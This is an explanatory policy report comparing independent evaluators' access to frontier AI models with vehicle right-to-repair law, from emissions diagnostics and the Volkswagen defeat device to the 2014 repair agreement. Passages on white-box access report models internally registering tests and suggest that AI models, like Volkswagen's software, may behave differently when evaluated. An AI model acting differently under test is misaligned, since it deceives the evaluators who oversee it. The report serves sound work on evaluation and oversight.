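# Access to Frontier AI Systems for Independent Evaluators, and the Precedent of Vehicle Repair Law

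## The access problem in AI evaluation and in car repair

Independent evaluation of artificial intelligence is the testing of an AI model by people who do not work for its developer, the company that trained it. It matters most for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The developer decides who may examine a model, so outsiders can test it only as deeply as the developer allows. Independent car mechanics came to depend on carmakers in a similar way once computers ran the car. Since 1990, lawmakers in several countries have made carmakers share diagnostic data, tools and repair information. Those laws have a much longer record of successes, disputes and failures than outside access to AI models has.

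### What an independent evaluator does

An evaluation usually starts from a worry about what a model could do, such as help someone break into computer networks. To test this, the evaluator writes tasks that an intruder would have to complete, gives them to the model with the necessary software tools, and scores the results. The evaluator then tries other instructions and tools, because a first failure may only reflect a poorly designed test.

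Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, call this a dangerous capability assessment and list three other kinds of work. Propensity assessments test for unwanted tendencies, such as deceiving users or sabotaging a task. Safeguard testing checks whether a model's protections hold when someone tries to get round them. Human uplift evaluations measure how much a model would help a malicious person do real harm. Some evaluators specialise, such as Apollo Research in deception and the firm Irregular in hacking skills. Governments do this work too, and the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

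Developers run such tests themselves and know the model better than any outsider. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for involving outsiders as well: a company's staff can share the same blind spots, and the company that must judge whether a model is too risky to release is also under commercial pressure to release it. Outside testing by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has already found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Developers accept the principle of outside testing, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes it as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards.

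Many frontier models run only on computers the developer controls, so outsiders reach them through an application programming interface (API), which takes requests and returns answers. The developer therefore chooses which version of the model the API uses, what it returns besides the answer, how many requests an evaluator may send and when the access ends. Before release, outsiders have no access unless the developer offers it.

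Those choices can determine what a test can find. Commercial models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and often come with classifiers, separate programs that block harmful questions and answers. If an evaluator asks for help with a weapon and gets nothing useful, the model may lack the knowledge, or the safeguards may have hidden it. To tell which, the evaluator needs a version without the safeguards, which only the developer can supply. Evaluators may also get too little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK institute had a week or less with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper argues that evaluators can usually find only the obvious weaknesses in periods that short, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

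Private contracts govern most of these arrangements. Brundage and colleagues found that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers, and whether its results are published. As of December 2025, most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. Agreements in 2026 then brought some evaluators inside AI companies.

### Three depths of access

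A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that training sets, and anyone who copies them has the model. The activations are the intermediate results for a particular text, so they change with each text while the weights stay the same. Checkpoints are copies of the weights that the developer saves at intervals during training. An evaluator who can test several checkpoints can see when an ability or unwanted behavior appeared.

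*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses three terms from software testing to describe how much of an AI system an evaluator can access.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and sees only the outputs. That can be enough to test whether a system discriminates unlawfully, an example from *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a chapter of a report by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. An evaluator could submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the decisions. The result holds only for the inputs tried. Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests of this sort and still have a bias in its underlying reasoning.

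Grey-box access adds some internal information. A common example is the log-probability of each token, the logarithm of the chance that the model assigned to it. This helps with a question such as how likely a model is to give one particular dangerous answer. Suppose the true chance is one in 10,000. An evaluator who collects 1,000 answers through a black box has about a 90% chance of never seeing the dangerous one, while a product with millions of users would produce it regularly. With log-probabilities the evaluator can calculate the chance directly. For an answer of *n* tokens,

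log P(answer) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ,

where each p is the probability of that token given the question and the tokens before it. The method has a limit, since it covers an answer that the evaluator can already write down and leaves out every possible rewording.

White-box access lets an evaluator study a model's activations and weights and retrain the model to see what emerges. Evaluators need this access to investigate, for example, whether a model internally registers a situation as a test when its written output gives no sign of this. If it does, good behaviour in the test may not carry over to ordinary use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's work on its own model Mythos Preview. Anthropic used contrasting sets of prompts to build probes, which detect a particular pattern in the activations, and also used a tool that puts activations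 into words. Written signs of test awareness appeared at a rate of 0.8%, and internal signs without written ones at 6.5%. The second figure is an estimate, because a probe can mistake a related pattern for the one it is meant to find, but an outsider with only black-box access could not have made that estimate.

Papers draw the borders between these levels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access and reserve "white-box" for cases where evaluators can also set the mathematical goal of that training. The two 2026 papers also disagree about access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which Charnock and colleagues class as black-box and Brundage and colleagues as grey-box. Readers therefore learn little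 from the term "grey-box access" without a list of what the evaluator could see and do.

Casper and colleagues use the term outside-the-box access for access to documentation, training data, source code and the results of the developer's own tests, none of which the three levels include. With these materials, an evaluator can target likely weak points and trace a fault to a decision made in training. Researchers study how much access of each kind an evaluation needs, though NTIA gave the basic answer in 2024, that it depends on the question the evaluator is trying to answer.

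### How a mechanic diagnoses a car

A modern car contains a network of small computers called electronic control units, each of which runs some function of the vehicle, such as the engine or the brakes. A premium car had about 100 of them in 2011 and may now have more than 150, according to figures in *Vehicle Repair* (2024), a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report to Congress.

The computers also check for faults. The California Air Resources Board's *On-Board Diagnostic II (OBD II) Systems Fact Sheet* describes how the on-board diagnostics (OBD) system does this for parts that affect exhaust emissions. The system runs a test routine on each part. When a part fails, the system switches on the "check engine" light and stores information about the fault, including a code that identifies it.

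A technician then plugs a scan tool into a port inside the car and reads the code. The code narrows down the possible faults but does not always identify the cause. If it indicates a weak catalytic converter, for instance, the converter may have worn out or the sensor that monitors it may be giving false readings. To find out which, the technician needs wiring diagrams and the carmaker's repair manual. After the repair, the technician may also need to use the tool to reprogram the car's computers so that they accept the new part.

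Car owners can take this work to an authorised dealer or an independent repairer. A dealer has a franchise agreement with the carmaker and generally gets its tools and information under that agreement. An independent repairer has no such agreement and buys tools and information from the carmaker, or from other companies that sell tools and manuals covering several makes. Carmakers also certify some independent body shops. *Access to Motor Vehicle Software and Data* (Scherer, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report, groups these shops with the dealers in the carmaker's own sales channel.

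Mechanics, like evaluators, can have partial access. One technician told GAO that a scan tool from an outside supplier could read basic data but not reach the tyre pressure system, so the shop had to send some cars to a dealer. The owner of another shop had difficulty programming the parts installed in many vehicles because the shop lacked the necessary access. GAO could not establish how common such gaps were. Most of the people it interviewed, on both the carmakers' and the repairers' sides, thought independent shops had generally had what they needed since 2014.

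The port is no longer the only way to get data out of a car. Telematics is a wireless link through which a car sends data to its maker and can receive commands and software. Scherer describes these systems as closed networks between the vehicle and the manufacturer's data centre. Carmakers told GAO that almost all cars of the 2023 model year in the United States sent some data this way. The eight carmakers GAO interviewed, and 11 of the 14 independent repair shops and associations, agreed that repairs did not yet require the wireless data, because the port supplied the same information. The repairers were concerned about losing customers, since a carmaker that learns of a fault first can tell the driver and suggest a nearby dealer.

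### What the two situations share

In both cases, a firm holds technical knowledge that outsiders need to check or repair its product properly. The firm has commercial and security reasons to keep that knowledge to itself.

Carmakers sell spare parts, and they license software, data, manuals and diagnostic tools to repair shops. According to Scherer, they also argue that open access could lower the quality of repairs, infringe their intellectual property and expose drivers to hackers. The hacking risk is real, since earlier work by GAO found that researchers had shown how an attacker could use a weakness in a telematics system to compromise many vehicles at once.

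Hurel and colleagues list model theft, leaked trade secrets and tampering among the dangers to AI developers of letting outsiders in. Google, itself a developer, supported their work, but Charnock and colleagues, who argue for wider access, describe much the same risks. Even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. A dishonest evaluator given a version without safeguards could use it to help commit the crimes that the test covers. Supervising visitors takes staff time, and an evaluator may publish something embarrassing. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, describes an impasse in which evaluators need to see a model's internal computations and developers refuse for fear of exposing trade secrets. This slightly overstates the problem, since Brundage and colleagues note a few collaborations in which government institutes had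 deeper access.

Commercial and security reasons lead to the same refusal, which makes the problem difficult for lawmakers. A lock on a car's computers can stop a thief and also send a customer to the dealer. A developer that withholds its model's weights protects them from theft and also avoids findings that might delay a product. An outsider can seldom tell which reason mattered more, and the firm may not have separated them itself.

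A car repairer restores a product that a customer already owns, while an evaluator of an AI model looks for dangers in a product that may not yet be on sale.

Five questions make it possible to compare one access rule with another, whether the rule is a statute or a private agreement.

1. Who holds the right? It may belong to the car's owner, to every independent repairer, or only to those whom an authority has approved. Under a voluntary arrangement nobody holds a right, and the firm can choose its examiners.

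2. What must the firm share? A law can list particular data and tools, but the list ages as the product changes. The alternative is a parity rule, under which outsiders get whatever a named group of insiders gets. For car repair those insiders are the authorised dealers. Apollo Research has proposed a parity rule for AI that would take the developer's own evaluators as the standard.

3. At what price and on what terms? A high enough price can shut outsiders out as firmly as a refusal. The carmakers that GAO interviewed sold subscriptions to repair information for periods from a day to a year. Checking a frontier model costs far more: Brundage and colleagues put even a limited audit at roughly $300,000 to $600,000, with great uncertainty. In AI the terms also include who may publish the findings.

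4. Under which security conditions? The firm may have to admit anyone, or only people with vetted access, meaning those who have passed a background or competence check. NTIA favoured vetting before researchers reach certain parts of an AI system. Conditions can also separate permission to read data from permission to change how the product works.

5. Who enforces the rule? A regulator may be able to fine the firm, a repairer may be able to sue, or an industry panel may hear complaints without any power to compel. Where no one enforces access, outsiders have to stay on good terms with the firm. Brundage and colleagues found AI evaluators in that position, dependent on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, which gives them a reason to keep quiet when the access is poor.

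## US emissions law: the standard diagnostic port and the Volkswagen fraud

Independent repairers in the United States got their first federal right to a car's diagnostic data from an air pollution law. In November 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act and directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to require diagnostic systems in all new cars and light trucks. The U.S. Code (2010) requires each system to detect faults or wear, at least in the catalytic converter and oxygen sensor, that could push the vehicle's emissions over the legal limit, and to keep doing so for the vehicle's useful life.

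Congress also required that outsiders be able to reach the stored fault codes through a connector that was the same on every vehicle. Anyone had to be able to use it without an access code or a device that only the carmaker supplied, and to read the data without special decoding equipment. These requirements took effect in model year 1994, although EPA could exempt classes of vehicle in 1994 and 1995 if compliance was not feasible. By model year 1996, new cars had the standard port. EPA later required diagnostic systems on the engines of large highway trucks, starting in 2010, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported.

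Mechanics can seldom complete a repair from fault codes alone, so the same subsection also covered manuals and other information. Carmakers had to give "any person engaged in the repairing or servicing of motor vehicles" the information needed to use the diagnostic system and make emission-related repairs. They could withhold trade secrets, but under a parity rule they could not claim that protection for information they gave their franchised dealers.

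### Why repair access came from a clean-air law

A warning light reduces pollution only if someone repairs the car, and most repairs happened outside dealerships. EPA's *Control of Air Pollution From Motor Vehicles and New Motor Vehicle Engines* (2003) cites industry estimates that independent technicians did up to 80% of all service and repair work. They also worked on more of the older cars, which are the most likely to pollute heavily. In the early 1990s, many carmakers had told EPA that their dealers had too few service bays for the roughly 200 million vehicles in use.

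Some senators wanted competition as well as clean air. In the 1990 debate, which EPA quotes at length, one senator spoke of getting the manuals to local gas stations so that owners would not have to drive 30 miles to a dealer. The senator described the aim as helping small businesses enter the repair trade.

Consumer law gave repairers much less than emissions law did. The Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 generally stops a manufacturer from making a warranty depend on branded parts or authorised service, but it does not require the manufacturer to share any data or tools. Glecker (2026), in *Will EV owners have the right to repair?*, concludes that the stronger precedent for repair access came from emissions regulation. One reason is that EPA already had leverage over carmakers, who cannot sell a new model in the United States without its certificate. However, the emissions law covered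 only repairs that affect emissions. States later passed laws covering the rest of the car.

### What the 2003 rule made carmakers share

EPA's *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (1995) first turned the statute into detailed duties. Carmakers had to list their repair documents and prices on a government website. They also had to either sell their own diagnostic tool to independent shops or give toolmakers the information to build an equivalent. Most sold their own tool. The few that chose to share information disagreed about how much the rule required, and toolmakers could not build products that matched the dealers' equipment.

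The 2003 rule replaced those general duties with long lists of specific ones. Each carmaker had to set up a website with the full text of its emission-related manuals, service bulletins and wiring diagrams. New material had to appear within six months of a model's launch, or earlier if dealers had it earlier, and stay online for at least 15 years. The site also had to explain what each diagnostic monitor measures, the conditions under which it runs, the codes it can set and the threshold at which it typically reports a fault.

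Carmakers had to write this explanation even if their dealers had never received one. EPA had previously treated the dealers' information as sufficient, but its review of service manuals and complaints from technicians showed that some dealers also lacked necessary information. EPA therefore kept parity with dealers as the minimum and added a list of required information, which it took largely from a parallel California rule. The California Air Resources Board had brought that rule into force in March 2003, and state law required the board to report to the legislature each year on how well the rule worked.

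Carmakers also had to sell independent shops the same diagnostic tools that dealers used, though they could remove functions unrelated to emissions if they lowered the price to match. They had to give toolmakers the technical details of how the car's computers communicate, including the commands that let a technician operate a part temporarily to test it. EPA adopted an industry standard for reprogramming, SAE J2534, starting with model year 2004. Under this standard, a technician runs the carmaker's software on an ordinary computer and connects to the car through a generic adapter, so a shop does not need a separate device for each make.

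Anyone who repaired vehicles for a living was entitled to the information without vetting. Toolmakers had to sign licensing or confidentiality agreements first. The rule also covered firms that train mechanics or compile manuals from several makes.

### How EPA judged a fair price

In its 2001 draft, EPA had proposed capping the price of access to a carmaker's website at $20 for a day, $300 for a month and $2,500 for a year. Almost everyone objected. Carmakers argued that Congress had given EPA no power to set prices. Repairers thought the caps were far too high, because most shops service many makes and would have to pay for each one. One trade association suggested $1, $30 and $365 instead. Actual prices varied widely. One repairer told EPA that Volvo charged about $1,700 a year for each model, while Hyundai charged nothing.

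EPA insisted that it had the power to cap prices but dropped the caps. Each carmaker instead had to send EPA its proposed charges and show that they were "fair and reasonable". The rule listed factors that EPA could take into account:

- what the carmaker's own dealers paid for similar information, after discounts
- the cost of preparing and distributing the information, without the cost of designing the car's computers
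- what other carmakers charged, and what the same carmaker had charged before
- whether repair shops could afford the price
- how the information was distributed, how many people used it and how often
- inflation

EPA had 180 days to decide and could later withdraw its approval. A carmaker that raised a price by 20% or more above inflation had to notify the agency. Offering information at an unfair price legally counted as withholding it, which was a violation. This prevented carmakers from evading the rule by overcharging, but it left much to EPA's judgement because the rule did not set how much weight each factor should have.

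### Trade secrets and car thieves

The rule did not require carmakers to publish algorithms, look-up tables or the values in those tables. A look-up table stores the engine computer's settings, such as how much fuel to inject at a given speed and load. The rule also exempted information used to design and manufacture parts, and toolmakers could not demand the engine's calibration. EPA reasoned that a mechanic needs to know what a monitor checks and when it reports a fault, but not the code that makes the decision, which is a sensible distinction for repair work.

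The security objection was that sharing repair information would help car thieves. Many cars had immobilisers, which stop the engine from starting unless the car's computer recognises the key. Technicians had to reset this system after some emission repairs, and EPA wanted independent shops to be able to do it. Honda replied that immobilisers had significantly reduced thefts of its cars, and that it could not hold outside shops to security agreements as it could its own dealers. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research group, warned that the information would inevitably reach thieves.

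EPA answered that a car the customer cannot drive away "has not been fully repaired". It also found that carmakers had not shown why a secure method for independents would be riskier than the one they already used with dealers. The carmakers' trade associations had weakened the objection by admitting that many members already gave independents this ability.

The final rule let carmakers keep reset codes off their websites if technicians could get them some other way. EPA accepted that the danger of theft was real and let carmakers ask for an exception until model year 2007, but a carmaker had to demonstrate that disclosure would significantly increase the risk. It also had to offer an alternative that was available within 24 hours, at a fair price and without a visit to a dealer. From model year 2008, technicians had to be able to reset the system without special tools.

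### A large penalty and little visible enforcement

A carmaker that broke the 2003 rule faced a civil penalty of up to $31,500 a day for each violation, rising with inflation. The public record shows little sign that EPA has penalized a carmaker under the rule for withholding repair information. One EPA settlement over diagnostics followed a report from Jaguar that its software apparently failed to monitor engine misfires continuously. That case concerned the defect itself and involved no accusation that Jaguar had kept manuals from mechanics.

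In July 2026, after President Trump issued a memorandum on the "freedom to fix", EPA (2026) sent manufacturers a letter restating the duties of the 2003 rule and adding that they do not extend to proprietary software code. The letter has no legal force of its own, and EPA mentions no past penalty in it. EPA does praise carmakers for cooperating with the National Automotive Service Task Force, a non-profit body in which carmakers, toolmakers and repairers identify and correct gaps in repair information. According to Trucks, Parts, Service's *EPA issues 'Freedom to Fix' directive*, EPA said it was not changing the law. MEMA Aftermarket Suppliers, a trade group for makers of replacement parts, said the memorandum dealt with only a small part of the problem.

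Few penalties could mean that most carmakers complied. EPA checked prices in advance and received yearly reports on how the websites performed, so it could correct some problems before they became violations. But eight years after the first rule, it found gaps in several carmakers' information, and its known response was to write a more detailed rule. It is hard to tell from this record how much of the access repairers gained came from the threat of a fine.

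### What the diagnostic port could not reveal

The port and the manuals help a technician find out why a car no longer works as its maker designed it, but they are of little use if the design itself is fraudulent. The carmaker writes the diagnostic software and so decides what counts as a fault. Volkswagen used its control over the engine software to sell diesel cars that exceeded the emission limits in ordinary driving.

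The official test made the fraud possible. A laboratory puts the car on rollers, called a chassis dynamometer, and a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The schedule is public and identical for every car, which makes the results comparable but also lets manufacturers know exactly what a test looks like.

In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the work and expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones. Thompson, Carder and colleagues published the results in May 2014 as *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. Their report did not name the cars, which later turned out to be a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

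The team put a portable emissions measurement system in each car and connected it to the tailpipe. The equipment recorded how much of the exhaust consisted of nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that damage the lungs and help to form smog. It also measured the flow of the exhaust, while a satellite receiver tracked the car's position and speed. From these measurements the engineers could calculate emissions per mile:

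E = (1/d) ∫ c(t) q(t) dt,

where d is the distance driven, c(t) is the share of nitrogen oxides in the exhaust by mass at time t, and q(t) is the mass of exhaust leaving the car per second.

On five California routes that included motorways, city streets and hills, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of 0.07 grams a mile, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally stayed at or below the limit, except on a hilly rural route. Neither diesel engines in general nor the portable equipment could therefore easily explain the Volkswagen results. Both Volkswagens then met the limit when tested on rollers at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory.

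The report covered only three cars and did not accuse anyone of fraud, but the difference between road and laboratory emissions was large enough that the Board and EPA asked Volkswagen to explain it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars to update their software, but the Board tested repaired cars in 2015 and found that emissions were still too high. The two agencies then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software contained a defeat device, the legal term for a design that weakens the emission controls outside the official test.

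EPA's notice of violation followed on 18 September and covered about 482,000 cars in the United States. According to the notice, the software recognised a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers, for example, can run for miles while its steering wheel hardly moves. When the inputs matched a test, the emission controls worked fully. Otherwise the software switched to a "road calibration" that made them less effective. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties for the emissions fraud and its attempts to hide it.

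### What the engine software contained

The road tests had shown that something was wrong, but not how it worked. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined the firmware, the software stored in the engine's control unit, without help from Volkswagen. Part of the evidence came from technical documents by Bosch, the control unit's manufacturer, that had leaked to people who modify cars for more power.

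They found that the firmware stored pairs of curves. Each pair gave a lower and an upper bound on how far a car would have travelled at each moment after the engine started if it was following a particular official test. The software compared the actual distance s(t) with these bounds:

s_low(t) ≤ s(t) ≤ s_high(t).

The car stayed in its cleaner mode until the driver had left the bounds of every pair, after which the software could switch to the dirtier mode. Volkswagen had labelled this function as engine noise control, and later versions also checked the steering wheel.

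The researchers then wrote a program to search other firmware for the same pattern and ran it on about 900 versions of Volkswagen Group firmware. It found a potential defeat device in more than 400 of them, across eight years of production. Road tests on that scale would have been very expensive. But the program could find only designs that resembled the known one. The researchers identified a much simpler device in a Fiat 500X through separate analysis. It reduced the cleaning of the exhaust filter for nitrogen oxides 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, by which time the European laboratory test, which lasted just under 20 minutes, would have ended.

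The 2003 rule had exempted this kind of information, including the curves. A mechanic who received everything the rule required manufacturers to disclose would still have had no right to see the algorithm that recognised a test or the table of values it used. EPA had based the exemption on what repair requires, and checking whether a manufacturer is honest requires a different exemption.

The West Virginia engineers had only what AI evaluators call black-box access. That was enough because they could choose the test conditions, and the software could not recognise a drive through Los Angeles as a test. They also did not need Volkswagen's permission, because the cars were on public roads, the emissions limit was published, and they could measure the exhaust from outside. Within a week of its notice, EPA told carmakers that it might add tests under ordinary driving conditions to look for defeat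 devices. The same approach is harder with AI models that recognise tests, since the developer controls both the model and the access to it.

But the engineers could not force Volkswagen to explain its results. The company held out for more than a year, until two regulators threatened to keep its new cars off the market.

### Copyright exemptions for vehicle software

Anyone in the United States who wanted to read a car's software, as Contag and colleagues did, also had to consider copyright law. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998 to combat digital piracy, prohibits bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work, including computer code. Scherer explains that the section therefore generally bars access to vehicle software without the carmaker's permission, even for the car's owner. Someone who breaks the rule wilfully and for commercial gain can face a fine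 of up to $500,000 and five years in prison for a first offence.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions for people whom the ban prevents from making lawful use of a work. In October 2015 the Librarian granted two that covered cars. The first let owners bypass locks to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify their vehicles. It excluded entertainment and telematics systems and did not let owners hire someone else to do the work. The second covered good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, including cars. Neither exemption took effect for vehicles until a year later.

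The EPA opposed the owners' exemption in July 2015, two months before it accused Volkswagen. It feared that owners would disable emission controls to get more power from the engine, which was a reasonable concern because some drivers do this. But the secrecy that kept owners from tampering with the software also protected Volkswagen, which had already tampered with it on several hundred thousand cars.

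The Librarian broadened the repair exemption in 2018 to let owners get help from others, and renewed it in 2021. In 2023 MEMA asked for a further exemption that would let owners and their representatives read, store and share the data a car produces. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission supported the request, arguing that the data are not themselves subject to copyright and that restricting access to them could harm competition among repairers and parts makers. Carmakers, other manufacturers and a coalition of entertainment companies opposed it. The Librarian granted the exemption in October 2024, but refused one for research on generative AI in the same round.

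An exemption of this kind is a limited safe harbour, a rule that protects good-faith testers from being sued or having their accounts closed. It removes only one legal risk, since other laws on hacking, safety and emissions still apply. It expires after three years unless the Librarian of Congress renews it. The research exemption does not clearly cover a search for emissions fraud, because it is meant for finding security flaws and a defeat device is a feature its maker intended.

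The exemptions are also limited in practice. The Librarian can allow people to bypass a lock but, as Scherer notes, has no authority to lift the separate ban on making and selling tools designed for the purpose. An owner or researcher with the skill to get past the lock may do so, but most mechanics would need to buy a tool that nobody may legally sell them. An exemption also does not require the carmaker to help. The Clean Air Act requires carmakers to provide repair information, but copyright law lets them keep the lock in place and leave researchers to find a way through.

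## Massachusetts 2012 and the national repair agreement

Repair trade groups began campaigning in 2001 for a law that covered the whole car, not just its emissions. They won the first such law in Massachusetts in 2012. Carmakers then accepted most of its terms nationwide in a voluntary agreement, and most of them have operated under it since 2014.

Massachusetts adopted two versions of the law in 2012. The legislature passed one in July, and in November 86% of voters approved another, called *An Act Protect* [sic] *Motor Vehicle Owners and Small Businesses*. The two conflicted, so in November 2013 the legislature replaced both with *An Act Relative to Automotive Repair*.

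### What the Massachusetts law required

The ballot law and the 2013 Act both used a parity rule. For cars from model year 2002 onwards, a carmaker had to sell owners and independent repairers the same diagnostic and repair information that it gave its dealers, in the same form. It also had to sell them diagnostic tools that could do everything the dealers' tools could. Under the ballot law, a carmaker that withheld the information from owners could not sell new cars in the state from model year 2015. The 2013 Act dropped this sales ban but extended coverage to heavy trucks.

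The two versions had different tests for a fair price. The ballot law allowed carmakers to charge no more than "fair market value" and barred them from treating independents worse than dealers. Market value is hard to establish for a repair manual that only one company can supply. The 2013 Act required "fair and reasonable terms" and listed eight factors for judging them, which closely follow the list in EPA's 2003 rule. Like EPA, the legislature did not say how to weigh the factors. It also did not require any agency to approve prices in advance, so a shop that thought a price unfair had to complain and, if necessary, sue.

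The ballot law required a common interface for diagnostic tools from model year 2015, using the SAE J2534 standard that EPA had already adopted for reprogramming. The 2013 Act gave carmakers until model year 2018 and more ways to comply. Carmakers had to let technicians reach the car's diagnostic system with an ordinary computer and a standard adapter, through a plain connection such as USB, or on the car's own display. They could still develop special devices for their dealers if they also sold them to independent repair shops.

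A carmaker had to give diagnostic information to companies that make scan tools for several makes of car only if they had a licence or similar agreement with it. It was not responsible for how well their tools worked. One technician told GAO that independent scan tools did not work on one carmaker's newer vehicles, which left the shop dependent on the carmaker's own tool. Such a gap does not necessarily break the law, provided the carmaker sells its own tool on fair terms.

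The Act does not require a carmaker to reveal trade secrets, and its definition of a trade secret is broad enough to include confidential technical information. Unlike the Clean Air Act, it makes no exception for information that dealers already have, so a carmaker could argue that a procedure it shares with hundreds of dealers is still secret.

Carmakers could also withhold the codes that reset an immobiliser if repairers could get them through a secure system run by the National Automotive Service Task Force (NASTF), the non-profit body that EPA later praised. Locksmiths and technicians who pass a background check can use the system to buy key codes and special tool functions from carmakers' websites, and NASTF monitors each transaction. NASTF told Congress that more than 8,000 people make over 300,000 of these transactions a year. Vetted access on this scale answers part of the objection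 that Honda and the insurers' researchers raised in 2003, because independents now get the codes under a security agreement.

The 2013 Act gave independent shops much weaker rights to wireless data. It excluded telematics, except that a carmaker had to share wireless repair data if it gave them to its dealers, a mechanic needed them for the repair, and the shop could not get them with the ordinary tools. A carmaker could therefore avoid the duty by keeping the data from its dealers as well. Six of the eight carmakers that GAO interviewed gave dealers no telematics data, so parity with dealers entitled independents to none. The other two gave dealers some data and offered independents similar access. Massachusetts voters tried to close this gap with a second ballot law in 2020.

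A shop that could not get what it needed had to report the problem through NASTF and give the carmaker 30 days to fix it. If the shop was still not satisfied, it could sue under the state's unfair business practices law. It first had to show that it had tried the repair with the information on the carmaker's website and had obtained and used the carmaker's diagnostic tool. These conditions discourage careless complaints, but a small shop may have to spend a lot before it can sue over a single car. A carmaker that solved the problem within the 30 days owed no more than the shop's actual losses.

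### The national memorandum of 2014

Carmakers sell the same models throughout the country, and after the Massachusetts vote they risked facing a different repair law in each state. In January 2014 their two trade associations, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers and Global Automakers, signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2014) with two repair industry groups, the Automotive Aftermarket Industry Association (AAIA) and the Coalition for Auto Repair Equality (CARE). The attached agreement copied most of the Massachusetts Act, including its price factors, its 2018 deadline for the common interface and its exception for telematics. It covered vehicles up to 14,000 pounds, and a separate agreement for heavier ones followed in 2015.

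In return, AAIA and CARE promised to oppose new state repair laws until January 2019 at the latest, as long as carmakers kept to the agreement. If a state passed one anyway, any carmaker could withdraw from the agreement in that state. The joint announcement, Sheehan's *Automakers and Aftermarket Move to Preserve Consumer Choice in Auto Repair* (2014), described the deal as "decisively ending" the debate over the right to repair.

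In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Right to Repair National Memorandum Of Understanding* (2014), the repair groups said they would have preferred a law but thought that winning one would take years and a great deal of money. They had also seen voluntary commitments before. According to NASTF, nearly all carmakers had agreed in 2008 to offer independent repairers the same information and tools their dealers had. Auto Service World's *NASTF Responds to Right-To-Repair Agreement* reports that the industry in Canada had settled for a voluntary standard several years earlier and given up on legislation.

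The memorandum did not have the force of law. Each carmaker endorsed it in a letter, but the repair groups told shops outside Massachusetts that they could not sue a carmaker for violating it. AAIA and CARE said they would withdraw and resume lobbying if carmakers failed to comply. The main pressure on carmakers was therefore the prospect of state laws, which they had signed the memorandum to avoid.

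Tom Tucker of Safelite, a company that repairs and replaces car windows, called the memorandum "a handshake agreement" in testimony collected in the Maryland Senate Finance Committee's *Consumer's Right to Repair Motor Vehicles* (2025). Tucker asked whether carmakers would let a customer buy a new car with a memorandum of understanding instead of a contract.

### How a dispute proceeds

The memorandum set out a procedure for shops and owners who believed that a carmaker had not kept its promise:

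1. The shop or owner writes to the carmaker, either directly or through NASTF, and explains which information or tool is missing.
2. The carmaker has 30 days to solve the problem, counted from the day it receives a reasonably clear and specific complaint.
3. A complainant who is not satisfied has 30 days to appeal to a panel of five. The carmakers' associations choose two members and the repair groups choose two. All four associations must agree on the chair, a professional mediator with no ties to any of them, and they share the cost equally.
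4. The panel tries to bring the two sides to an agreement. If that fails, it must issue a decision within 30 days of receiving the appeal, unless they allow it more time.
5. The panel sends the decision to the complainant, the carmaker and the four associations. If the dispute continues, the complainant may take "whatever legal measures are available".

Even a shop that appealed at once could wait 60 days for a decision that the carmaker could then ignore. Outside Massachusetts, the fifth step was of little use because the memorandum itself gave the shop no right to sue.

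### Few complaints, and two explanations

At GAO's request, NASTF, which now manages the procedure, provided all 238 complaints that shops and others had filed between December 2020 and June 2023, or about 95 a year. In an undated letter to a House subcommittee, NASTF gives a higher average of 140 requests a year. *Testimony of Bill Hanvey* (Hanvey, 2026) puts the number of independent repair shops in the country at more than 265,000. Even NASTF's higher figure amounts to only about one complaint a year for every 1,900 shops.

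Much less is known about how the complaints ended. GAO does not report outcomes or say how many cases reached the panel, and there is little public record of any panel decisions. NASTF reports that it resolves 90% of requests but does not explain what counts as resolved. The figure might include both shops that got a missing tool and shops that learned they had used the wrong web page. GAO also did not count the complaints about lack of access because it found them hard to identify.

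One explanation for the low number is that access generally works. NASTF says most carmakers support repairers very well, and that most requests concern computer problems, which often affect dealers too. The dealers' association, NADA, describes the memorandum as "working as intended". This fits the generally favourable answers both sides gave GAO in interviews.

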